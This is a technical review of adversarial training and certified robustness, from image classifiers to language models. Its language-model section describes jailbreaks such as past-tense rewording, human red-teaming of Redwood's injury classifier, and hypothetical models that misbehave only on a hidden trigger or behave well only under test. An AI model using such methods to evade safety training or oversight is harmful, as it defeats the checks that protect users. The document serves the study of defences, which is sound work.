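With three or more classes, the input with the highest cross-entropy can differ from the input with the worst margin. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) base a more general objection to the min-max formulation on this difference in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Suppose there are ten classes and an attack can reach two points. At the first, the correct class has a probability of 0.11 and no other class exceeds 0.10. At the second, the correct class has 0.49 and one rival has 0.51. The losses are 2.21 and 0.71, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy chooses the first point, which the network classifies correctly, and misses the error at the second.

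Robey and colleagues therefore give the attack and the training different objectives. For each incorrect class, the attack maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score, then keeps the point where this difference is largest. If the true maximum is positive, the point that attains it is an adversarial example; otherwise none exists. Training then minimises cross-entropy at the point the attack kept. The game is no longer zero-sum, because one side's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss.

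Their claim that maximising cross-entropy voids all robustness guarantees is too strong. As in the first section, a low average worst-case loss still limits the share of vulnerable training inputs. The new objective gives a tighter limit, because the loss at the point it selects cannot exceed the highest loss in the perturbation set. In the example, these two losses are 0.71 and 2.21.

Both limits require the true maximum, and finding the lowest margin of a deep network is as hard as complete verification. Robey and colleagues' algorithm, BETA, searches by gradient steps and can miss the maximum. Their description of BETA as free of heuristics fits its objective better than its search.

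In experiments on robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, BETA matched AutoAttack's estimates of robust accuracy. Robey (2024) reports in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that BETA used 30 steps and a single start, while AutoAttack ran four attacks with 100 steps and five restarts. BETA repeats its search for each incorrect class, so it still took 270 gradient steps per image. Training on BETA gave robustness comparable to that of standard methods and avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new data falls as training continues.

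### Very wide networks

Another group of theorems relies on the fact that a very wide network can fit the data with very little change to its weights. Near the random starting weights, the network's output is almost linear in the weights, so a loss that is convex in the output is almost convex in the weights.

In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved a convergence result for ReLU networks of any depth and for any attack. They treat training as a repeated game in which the attack determines a new loss function at every step. A standard result on such games shows that the average loss of gradient descent is almost as low as that of the best fixed weights. If some weights near the starting point have a low worst-case loss, their loss is low on every function the attack produces, so training must reach a low loss too.

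But the theorem guarantees a low loss only against the attack used in training. It covers an "attack" that returns every input unchanged, in which case it guarantees only a low ordinary loss. It also requires a width of order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, where H is the number of layers, R is the size of the permitted weight change and ε is the error. With H = 5, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10¹⁸ neurons per layer, ignoring constants. For a version with one hidden layer, Gao and colleagues also proved that robust weights exist near the initial weights, but the required width grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates.

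*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) removed that exponential growth for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It scales inputs to length 1 and assumes that any two training inputs are at least δ apart. The width is then polynomial in d and in (n/ε)^(1/γ), where n is the number of training inputs, ρ is the l2 budget and γ = δ(δ − 2ρ). At ρ = 0.05, a separation of 1.22 makes the exponent 1/γ equal to 0.73. If the closest pair is only 0.3 apart, the exponent is about 17, and with 50,000 inputs and ε = 0.1, (n/ε)^(1/γ) is about 10⁹⁵. This result also covers only the training data and the attack used in training.

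Gao and colleagues' result on capacity does not depend on the attack. A class of models needs a VC dimension (a standard measure of capacity) of order n × d to robustly fit every possible labelling of n well-separated points in d dimensions. Without robustness, order n ln n is enough. For data the size of CIFAR-10, the first figure is about 280 times the second, ignoring constants. Real labels are far less arbitrary than the theorem allows, so this at most partly explains why robust networks benefit from size.

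Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, proved a stronger kind of convergence for games between two networks. The networks take turns making gradient steps, and with high probability they approach an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its own weights. The result applies to networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, and the objective must be strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's. The required width is of order n³/d for n training examples of dimension d, or about 40 billion neurons for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

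The theorem does not cover PGD training, where the adversary chooses pixels directly and the loss is generally not concave in those pixels. A second theorem covers players that choose inputs, but only for networks whose weights are random and fixed.

### Robust training as a convex program

Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, avoid gradient descent on the network's weights by building on a 2020 result by Pilanci and Ergen about ordinary training. Each ReLU neuron is active on some training inputs and inactive on the rest. Once this activation pattern is fixed, the neuron's outputs on the training data are linear in its weights. Pilanci and Ergen included every possible pattern in one large convex program, with constraints that hold each neuron to its pattern. With a convex loss and a standard penalty on large weights, the program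 has the same optimum as the original training problem if the network is wide enough, and n + 1 hidden neurons always suffice for n training inputs.

In the robust version, no neuron may switch state anywhere in the perturbation set of any training input. For l-infinity changes, a neuron with weights v must satisfy

|v · x| ≥ ε‖v‖₁

at every training input x. The network is then linear on each perturbation set, so the formula for linear classifiers gives the exact worst case. With two classes and the hinge loss, the worst-case loss at x is

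max(0, 1 − margin at x + ε‖s‖₁)

where s is the network's slope at x. The whole problem is convex, and a solver can find its global optimum without tuning a learning rate. The loss it reports is the true worst-case training loss of the resulting network.

This is the best network only among those that obey the constraint. The constraint would exclude the two-ReLU function g from the first section if 0.4 were a training input with a budget of 0.3, because both of its ReLUs switch at 0.5. When inputs lie on a line and neighbouring training points are less than 2ε apart, no neuron can switch between them, so the network must be linear across the whole range of the data. Bai and colleagues therefore describe their optimum as an upper bound on that of the unrestricted problem. The two are the same when ε is zero.

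The number of patterns is the main obstacle. For n training inputs that span r dimensions, there can be up to 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r patterns before any perturbation. This bound is about 72,000 for 100 inputs in two dimensions and about 10⁵⁰⁶⁰ for CIFAR-10. The robust program may need more patterns because perturbed inputs can produce additional ones.

In practice, Bai and colleagues sample patterns at random. With 1,000 training inputs, about 40,000 patterns are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that one more random pattern has at most a 5% chance of lowering the loss. But a rare pattern could still lower the loss substantially, so their theorem does not directly bound the distance to the exact optimum. They also give an algorithm whose time per iteration grows like n²d² for the squared loss. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*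 (2024) extends the approach to two-layer networks with polynomial activations.

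## Language models: failures with no agreed perturbation set

The guarantees described so far cover a defined set of changes to a known input. Such a set makes sense for a photograph, because small changes to its pixels should not change its label. A language model may respond harmfully to a prompt unlike any in its training data, and researchers have not agreed on how to specify the prompts a guarantee should cover. Defining which outputs count as failures can be just as hard.

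### The specification problem

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compared adversarial training, verification and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as ways to prevent a model from failing catastrophically on rare or unfamiliar inputs. He assumed that a capable overseer could recognise a catastrophic output when shown one.

Adversarial training does not fix failures that the adversary misses. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. Finding the 20th would take about 12 days, and finding the 30th would take a thousand times as long. A model is used in far more situations than its developers can test, so some failures would first appear after deployment.

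Verification could rule out failures, but it needs a formal definition of failure. An image classifier fails if some permitted change to the image alters its prediction. Nobody can write a comparable definition of "harmful". Christiano thought this looked at first like a fatal objection. One of his responses was to train a slow, careful model of the overseer's judgement and use it as the specification. A verifier would then prove that a faster model never does anything the slow model would reject. The slow model must be trustworthy, so he suggested starting with a narrow range of questions and building up in stages.

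One critic objected that verifiers must evaluate the specification an enormous number of times, which is impractical if each evaluation takes a lot of computation. Christiano replied that verification might add little to the total computation if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the model's main task is hard to learn.

Christiano also suggested giving the adversary more options than it has, which can make a proof much shorter. The triangle relaxation does this by letting the adversary choose hidden values that no input can produce. For a language model, the overseer would have to judge such impossible situations, and he expected the result to be a statistical statement instead of an ordinary certificate.

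He was more hopeful about interpretability for failures that require intelligence. Training develops a model's intelligence, so the parts responsible for such a failure should also be active on training data, where researchers can study them. But if researchers repeatedly train away the faults that interpretability tools detect, they may be left with only the faults that the tools cannot detect.

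### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training on a failure that people can recognise but cannot define formally. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to generate a fourth sentence after three sentences of a story. A classifier with 304 million parameters filtered out any sentence it classified as introducing a physical injury. The "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier let through. Ziegler told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that if the team had had an automatic test for injuries, they might have been tempted to run it far more often than human oversight would allow.

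The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled excerpts. Contractors then wrote injurious passages that it rated as safe, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. In the final round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score. The three rounds supplied 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples. These replaced randomly chosen excerpts, so every classifier trained on the same amount of data.

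| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious test passages missed | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The miss rate was low mainly because the threshold was strict. The classifiers rejected any passage with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%, including roughly a quarter of harmless passages. This barely affected story quality, as raters preferred the final system's output to unfiltered output 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. Because there were only two misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could easily have failed to detect a moderate improvement.

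Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure. Passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers, which suggests that most of its weaknesses were old ones that training had not removed.

The team later said that its first announcement had been too positive. It had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but one member took about 40 minutes to write a plainly violent passage that the final classifier gave a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the adversarial examples. It did not think the experiment was good evidence against adversarial training in general, because the contractors had written mostly borderline cases and the team had updated the classifier only once during the final round.

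A current language model would probably recognise injuries much better than this small classifier from 2022. Even so, the time people need to find one failure puts no upper bound on how many remain.

### Describing inputs instead of producing them

Some harmful inputs may be impossible to produce during training. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, gives Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. An adversary could not test the model on those factors without finding them first. Hubinger also describes a model that misbehaves only when given a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody knew at the time whether such a proof existed, so an adversary could not even have shown that such an input was possible.

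In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe a class of inputs, such as "any input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Training then penalises the model by

P(an input in use fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that it fits)

If one input in a million fits, and the model misbehaves on half of those, the penalty is 0.0000005. Over a million independent uses, the chance of at least one such failure is about 39%.

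If both probabilities are correct, the penalty is a lower bound on the model's overall failure probability, because it counts only failures that fit the description. An ordinary attack also gives a lower bound. The bound is exact when the description covers every failure. The description "any input at all" always does, but then the overseer must estimate the whole failure probability without the adversary's help.

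The overseer is an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can consult it. Hubinger lists the conditions under which the scheme would give a guarantee. The overseer must remain trustworthy even though it relies on the model it is checking. Whenever it estimates that the failure probability is below a chosen limit, the true probability must also be below that limit. If the true probability is above the limit, the adversary must be able to find a description that would convince the overseer of this. Training must also be able to find a capable model whose good behaviour the overseer can verify. Hubinger considers this last condition the most critical, and it depends on much better interpretability tools. He does not prove that any training method meets these conditions.

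Random testing offers a weaker guarantee. If a model passes n tests, and every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in m later uses is

m / (m + n + 1)

After a million successful tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses but 50% over the next million. The formula assumes that tests and later uses come from the same distribution, so it does not apply to a model that can distinguish them and behaves well only in tests.

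### Training on perturbed representations

Much recent work concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Searching for a harmful sequence of tokens is slow because the attacker must choose among separate symbols. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings instead, so it can use PGD.

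Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write out the method. For each harmful request, the attack moves every token's embedding by an l2 distance of at most ε, looking for the change that makes a chosen harmful response most likely. Training then minimises

weight × ln[ P(harmful response) / P(safe response) ] + ordinary loss on harmless requests

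with both probabilities computed at the perturbed embeddings. If the harmful response is 100 times as likely as the safe one, the logarithm is 4.6. Reversing the ratio brings it down to −4.6.

This method's perturbation set differs from the set of possible jailbreaks. Most points in it correspond to no text. It also excludes jailbreaks that add words at the end, because shifting the existing embeddings cannot lengthen the list. Even a proof that the model refuses everywhere in the set would therefore not cover those jailbreaks.

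Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to deeper layers. The version tested in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 PGD steps to find perturbations at the embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24, with an l2 limit of 6. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) removes the need for a target and reports much better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers a lighter alternative to updating all the model's weights. MixAT, described in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), adds some attacks on real text. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) uses random perturbations of hidden layers instead of an attack.

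Fu and Wang also prove a theorem about continuous adversarial training, but it covers only simplified transformers with linear attention that solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. The adversary shifts the numbers in the last few examples. The theorem gives an upper bound on the resulting error, and this bound falls as the training perturbations grow. Fu and Wang overstate the result when they say it clearly explains why the method resists jailbreaks. The error need not fall when its upper bound does, and shifting numbers in a regression problem is very different from rewording a request.

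Because the theorem's bound depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, Fu and Wang added a penalty on how much those values vary. In tests on six language models and six kinds of jailbreak, the penalty improved the balance between robustness and usefulness. This result is empirical, so it doesn't provide a formal guarantee for any of the six models.

### What text certificates cover

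Researchers have proved robustness for text classifiers, but only against narrowly defined edits. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains why interval bounds work badly here. If the adversary may replace any one character, the intervals at every position must cover every character's embedding, so the resulting box contains every text of the same length. Earlier interval methods therefore mostly limited the adversary to replacing words with listed synonyms. Intervals also cannot represent insertions or deletions, which change the length of the text.

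Abad Rocamora and colleagues' method, LipsLev, uses a Lipschitz limit instead. It measures changes by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. If each edit can change the margin by at most G, a margin of m certifies the prediction against any number of edits below m/G. With m = 2.5 and G = 1, that is up to two edits. To find G, LipsLev multiplies together one constant per layer. The embedding layer's constant is the larger of the length of the longest embedding, which limits the effect of an insertion or deletion, and the largest distance between two embeddings, which limits the effect of a replacement.

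On AG-News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, LipsLev certified 38.80% of test texts against one character edit and 13.93% against two. Certification takes a single pass through the network and is at least 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. The certificates are deterministic but apply only to convolutional classifiers. The method does not carry over directly to large language models because ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

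Randomized smoothing can handle larger models. *CluCERT* (2025) randomly replaces words in a sentence with similar ones and takes a majority vote of the model's classifications. Its certificates cover changes to a small number of words. *AdaptDel* (2025) takes the vote over copies of the input with random deletions. A majority vote needs a fixed list of possible answers, but a chatbot writes free text. To certify a chatbot's safety this way, someone must first sort its responses into classes such as harmful and harmless, which brings back the specification problem. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that generate text about images, but certifies them only against changes to the image, not the prompt.

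Certified defences against jailbreaks rely on automated attacks being easy to disrupt with small changes to the text, according to *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026). A persuasive request in ordinary language may not have that weakness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models at the time. Changing "how do I" to "how did people" takes eight character edits, well beyond the one or two that LipsLev certified.

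### Why robustness is harder to measure

Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made adversarial robustness harder to define, achieve and evaluate. Researchers usually allow any prompt as an attack, but that includes trivial cases, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage the user supplied. Whether an attack succeeds is also a matter of judgement. Because neither the attacks nor the failures are formally defined, Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences. They count training on perturbed representations among the ad hoc methods whose security nobody can formally quantify.

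Evaluators often use another language model to judge whether a response is harmful. An attack can fool the judge as well as the model under test. A defence that filters its outputs with the same judge would always get a perfect score, even if the judge missed many harmful responses.

Schwinn and colleagues add that benchmarks often fail to separate robustness from the behaviour a developer chose. Some count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. If a developer never trained a model to avoid this, the model may do it without any attack, so the score is little use as a measure of robustness. They also doubt that automated attacks are strong enough to measure robustness, since these attacks often failed even on undefended models and did worse than human attackers. That judgement dates from early 2025, and attacks run by AI agents may since have come closer to human performance.

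Both groups recommend studying smaller, precisely defined problems. Schwinn and colleagues propose training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Evaluators then know that a successful input exists, so a failed search shows that the attack is weak. They also propose testing only whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general.

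If a program can fully check for a forbidden output, a developer can run that program on every response and block any that fail. This guarantees that no forbidden output reaches the user, whatever the prompt, without any special training. Benchmarks of this kind are therefore more useful for comparing attacks than for developing guarantees against harms that no program can define.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple benchmarks may draw attention away from real threats. People found the past-tense jailbreak by experimenting with language, and automated attacks had missed it. Schwinn and colleagues also note that meaningful text gives defenders an advantage they lacked with images, because filters can examine both the request and the response. Such filters have performed well in tests, but like Redwood's classifier, they rely on a learned judgement of harm.

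## Why attacks remain the default, and how scarce the alternatives are

Training on attacks gives no worst-case guarantee, but it works on almost any model and perturbation set. Every provable method restricts the model, the perturbation set, or both. The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it proves | Norm and model | When the proof comes | Largest scale reached | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
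| Training on attacks | Nothing about the worst case | Any norm; any differentiable model | Never | ImageNet | Several times the computation of ordinary training |
| Boosted stumps and trees | Exact worst-case loss for stumps, a bound for trees | l-infinity; sums of simple rules | During training | CIFAR-10 | Low accuracy on photographs |
| Wasserstein penalty above its threshold | Exact penalised loss and a bound on the average loss | Average squared l2 distance; smooth networks | During training | A small MNIST network | The adversary hardly moves |
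| Linear relaxations | An upper bound on the loss, and certificates | Mainly l-infinity; ReLU networks | During and after training | ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels | Clean accuracy and slow bounds |
| Interval bounds | An upper bound on the loss, and certificates | l-infinity; mainly ReLU networks | During and after training | ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels | Clean accuracy |
| Combined losses | Certificates only | l-infinity; ReLU networks | After training | ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels | Clean accuracy and days of verification |
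| Lipschitz networks | Certificates from a single pass | l2, or l-infinity with special neurons; constrained layers | During and after training | ImageNet, two billion parameters | Clean accuracy and small radii |
| Randomized smoothing | Certificates that hold with high probability | Mainly l2; any classifier, after smoothing | After training | ImageNet | Thousands of passes per certificate |
| Convergence theorems | Training reaches a low loss, often against the training attack only | Mostly l2; linear, one hidden layer or extreme width | Before training | Far below current networks | Assumptions that real networks do not meet |

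The strongest guarantees apply to the simplest models. The methods that work on full-size ImageNet photographs either replace an ordinary network's layers with ones that limit how much the output can change, as Lipschitz networks do, or certify a vote over the network's answers to noisy copies of the input, as smoothing does. Both avoid having to analyse an ordinary network.

Which method works depends largely on the perturbation norm. Interval arithmetic suits the l-infinity norm because the perturbation set is already a box. For an l2 budget of 1, the smallest box around the set lets every pixel take any value from 0 to 1, so the resulting bound is useless. CTBENCH gives this example but overstates the problem when it says that no scalable deterministic training method exists for norms other than l-infinity. That is true of bound propagation, but Lipschitz networks had been giving deterministic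 l2 certificates for years.

Scores measured under different norms or budgets can't be used to rank methods, and a comparison can still mislead when the dataset, norm and budget match. Mao and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 results in the l-infinity norm with those of a 2024 smoothing method, which certified 51.98% of images at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255. MTL-IBP certified 64.41% and 35.41%. They concluded that deterministic methods dominate in this norm. The evidence supports that conclusion at 8/255, but at 2/255 Salman and colleagues had already certified 68.2% by smoothing in 2019, using extra training data.

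### How scarce the research is

Research on adversarial examples is plentiful. Security researcher Nicholas Carlini's public list of papers on the subject had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group there has continued the list, using a program that classifies new papers by their text, and counted 2,806 more by 1 September 2026.

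The list does not separate provable methods from empirical ones, so their shares have to be estimated by a proxy, such as the wording of titles. Among the 145 highest-scoring papers for August 2026, four titles contain "certified" or "certifiable" and four contain "adversarial training". Many more describe attacks. If the share with "certified" or "certifiable" held all year, it would come to about 77 papers, although a count of four could easily be half or double the typical figure. Titles are also a crude guide, since the four certified papers concern robots, document retrieval and language models, and none has "certified training" in its title.

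Benchmarks also suggest that far more teams have submitted attack-trained models to a shared test than models with certified training. Bunzel's survey of RobustBench covered 186 adversarially trained models, whereas CTBENCH compares six certified training methods. The ratio exaggerates the difference, because one training method can produce many leaderboard entries.

Certified training is therefore a small but active field, with new methods introduced in most years since 2018. In the twelve months to November 2026, De Palma, Melis and colleagues published new ways to train certified networks from attack-trained teachers, Hu and colleagues scaled Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters, and Sun and colleagues adapted the noise in smoothing to each input. Researchers have also begun to examine the field's reliability. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model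 Seeds* (2026) studies how much certified robustness varies when only the random seed of a training run changes.

Exact inner maximisation and convergence proofs for realistic networks are much rarer. None of the exact or convergence results in the table extends to the seven-layer convolutional network that is the standard test case in certified training. Neglect alone cannot explain this, because finding the exact maximum is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

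"Scarce" is thus a fair description of theorems about attack-based training of deep networks, and a misleading one for certified training.

### What makes attacks convenient

PGD needs a gradient and a way to project back onto the perturbation set. To defend against a new kind of perturbation, a researcher can often replace the projection and keep everything else, whereas provable methods usually need new mathematics.

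For one experiment in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) let the adversary move an image only along a few randomly chosen directions. The attack became a simple search along each direction, but the Wong and Kolter bound needed a new derivation for its input layer. It also could no longer use the random projections that make it fast, because those work only for l2 and l-infinity sets. They had to use a smaller network than in their main experiments.

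Attack training also needs simpler code. Certified training adds a schedule for the perturbation budget, a special initialisation, extra penalties and weights to balance several losses. Mao and colleagues found implementation errors in earlier work and judged that only a close reading of the code could reveal them. Attack training can fail too, as the collapse of single-step methods shows, but a stronger attack usually exposes the failure quickly.

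Training on attacks takes less computation than some certified training methods but not all, contrary to the usual claim. It is much faster than training with linear relaxations, but in tests by Gowal and colleagues, an epoch of interval training took less than half as long as one with seven-step PGD. The heavy computation in the best l-infinity methods comes after training, when a verifier certifies the test images. A team that trains on attacks skips this step and gets no certificates.

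### The 2023 comparison

De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested whether certified training also lowers accuracy under attack. They trained the same architecture on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, using either ten-step PGD attacks or one of four certified methods: the Wong and Kolter bound, two versions of interval training, and CROWN-IBP. They evaluated every network with an extended version of AutoAttack, so the robust scores below are upper bounds on true robustness.

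For each budget, the table compares attack training with a certified method that did best or nearly best. "Fast IBP" is the interval method of Shi and colleagues. The accuracies in the table are converted from the error rates originally reported.

| Dataset and budget | Attack-trained, clean | Attack-trained, AutoAttack | Certified method | Certified, clean | Certified, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
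| MNIST, l-infinity 0.4 | 99.2% | 67.9% | Fast IBP | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, l2 1.0 | 99.4% | 95.2% | Wong and Kolter | 95.1% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 4/255 | 80.7% | 49.4% | Fast IBP | 55.1% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 76.1% | 30.2% | Fast IBP | about 46% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 72/255 | 82.8% | 61.4% | Wong and Kolter | 42.6% | 37.0% |

Attack training gives higher clean accuracy in every setting and higher accuracy under attack in most, by up to 20 points on TinyImageNet. The clearest exception is MNIST under l-infinity perturbations, where Fast IBP was more robust at every budget and its lead grew to more than 20 points at 0.4. This may be because ten attack steps are too few to find the worst perturbations in such a large set.

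The exception at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 deserves less weight because comparing small networks favors certified training. Attack training gains a great deal from size, and the attack-trained network reached only 30.2%, well below the 44.04% of the much larger network trained by the 2017 procedure.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap by varying one factor at a time. The gap widened as the budget grew, as points of different classes moved closer together, and as the perturbation set included directions that point more directly at the decision boundary. In each case, training also produced more unstable ReLUs, where convex relaxations are loosest. They acknowledge that they could not vary the number of unstable ReLUs alone, so the evidence is correlational.

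A bound can be a worse training target than an attack, even when the attack finds nearly the true worst case. In the experiment with a few random directions, searching along each direction made the attack nearly exact. With the largest number of directions on CIFAR-10, training on the attack gave up to 15 points higher clean accuracy and 5 points higher robust accuracy than training on the bound.

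In the same study, the Wong and Kolter bound, the tightest in the comparison, trained better networks than the looser bounds under l2 perturbations and at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The common generalisation that looser relaxations such as interval bounds train better networks therefore doesn't always hold, though it often does under large l-infinity budgets.

### What changed with newer methods

Unlike the 2023 study, CTBENCH included combined losses. It used the same architecture for all its networks. Its stronger attack-based method, EDAC, dates from 2023 and changes how training computes gradient steps. The table compares EDAC with the certified method that certified the most images.

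| Benchmark | EDAC, clean | EDAC, under attack | Certified method | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.58% | 98.95% | TAPS | 99.16% | 98.58% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.51% | 95.02% | TAPS | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 89.18% | 72.42% | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.95% | 42.48% | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
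| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.79% | 33.16% | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

EDAC has the best accuracy in every row, both on clean images and under attack. Its lead is below one point on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it is about 5 to 6 points under attack and much larger on clean images.

Mao and colleagues also report that certified training can beat plain PGD training on accuracy under attack at 8/255, with 36.11% for SABR and 35.93% for PGD. The PGD baseline was probably weak, because a teacher model that Melis and colleagues trained on attacks reached 41.99% at the same perturbation budget.

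Accuracy is still a reason to prefer training on heuristic attacks over the newer methods, except on easy data. But this depends on treating accuracy under attack as if it were the true robust accuracy.

### What a failed attack leaves open

EDAC's 72.42% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy. Networks trained on PGD have a good record, which makes a sudden collapse unlikely but doesn't quantify the risk.

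Engineers who must justify a critical system often write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Attack results can support the claim that the listed attacks failed, but not a claim about all permitted changes to the input, and an adversary could try a new attack.

A certificate does support that wider claim, but a safety case also requires the real hazard to lie inside the perturbation set. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption and found that neither attack training nor certified training helped with changes in brightness, which may alter every pixel by more than the certified budget allows.

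Certified predictions can also be wrong. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, smoothed an ImageNet classifier and certified 70.06% of its predictions at an l2 radius of 0.14. Only 56.08% of all predictions were both certified and correct, so about one in five certified predictions (about 14% of the total) was wrong.

Certified training methods tend to fail on the same difficult images, which limits the benefit of combining them. Mao and colleagues ran six such methods on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3 and checked which of the 10,000 test images each network could certify. None of the networks could certify 452 of the images. If their failures had been independent, at least one network would have certified practically every image.

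### Where certificates have found uses

The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues checked in 2017 remain a good example of formal proof in aviation research. Those networks were trained in the ordinary way, and their small size made the proofs possible. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites later work that applies verification to vision-based driving and medical imaging. A verifier can examine a network however it was trained, so these examples do not by themselves show that certified training is being used.

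Lipschitz networks have come closer to practical use. Brau and colleagues describe exploratory work on medical image segmentation, where a model labels each pixel of a scan, and an audio application unrelated to attacks. Software that imitates an analogue circuit repeats a calculation until the result settles, which is certain to happen only if each repetition shrinks differences. A network with a built-in Lipschitz limit can meet that condition by design, while an unconstrained network might meet it but isn't guaranteed to.

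In each of these cases the engineers can write down the property they need. That matters more than the choice of industry.

Speed is another obstacle to using certificates on live inputs. Even the fairly efficient version of smoothing that Zargarbashi and colleagues used as their baseline needs about 2,000 passes per image. They propose a test that needs less computation but gives up the guarantee for each input. It applies a simple rule, such as accepting a prediction if the top score exceeds a threshold. The operator uses a sample of unlabelled inputs to set the threshold so that, on average, the rule accepts predictions flipped by an adversary on at most a chosen share of all future inputs. The calculation uses smoothing bounds to allow for the worst permitted change to each input.

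With the share set at 5%, the rule accepted 56.11% of ImageNet predictions and needed 51 passes per image, 50 of them to find the majority label. Another version, which falls back on the full certificate when the rule rejects an input, accepted 72.35% and averaged 829 passes per image.

The weaker guarantee holds only on average over inputs, so all the failures could fall on one class. It also assumes that the original inputs resemble the calibration sample. An attacker who can choose which images to submit, as well as how to alter them, could break that assumption.

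### When lower clean accuracy is worth it

Whether the convenience of training on attacks outweighs the lack of a formal guarantee depends on how many inputs an adversary alters, how much harm an error does, and how likely the robustness measured by attacks is to be badly wrong. The CTBENCH results for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255 allow a worked example.

Suppose a system classifies 1,000 images, and an adversary alters 50 of them within the budget. Each error does 1 unit of harm on an unaltered image and 20 units on an altered one.

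The EDAC network gets 10.82% of the 950 unaltered images wrong, which costs about 103. If its score under attack is its true robust accuracy, it gets 27.58% of the altered images wrong, which costs 276 and brings the total to 379. If an adversary has a new attack that succeeds on every image, the altered images cost 1,000 and the total is 1,103.

The MTL-IBP network makes more mistakes on unaltered images, at a cost of 201. Its certified accuracy limits errors on altered images to 35.59%, at a cost of at most 356, so the total cost is at most 557 whatever attack the adversary uses.

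| Network | Cost if known attacks are the worst | Cost if a new attack always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| EDAC | 379 | 1,103 |
| MTL-IBP | 524 | at most 557 |

An operator who must keep the cost below 600 under any permitted attack has to choose the certified network and accept its lower clean accuracy.

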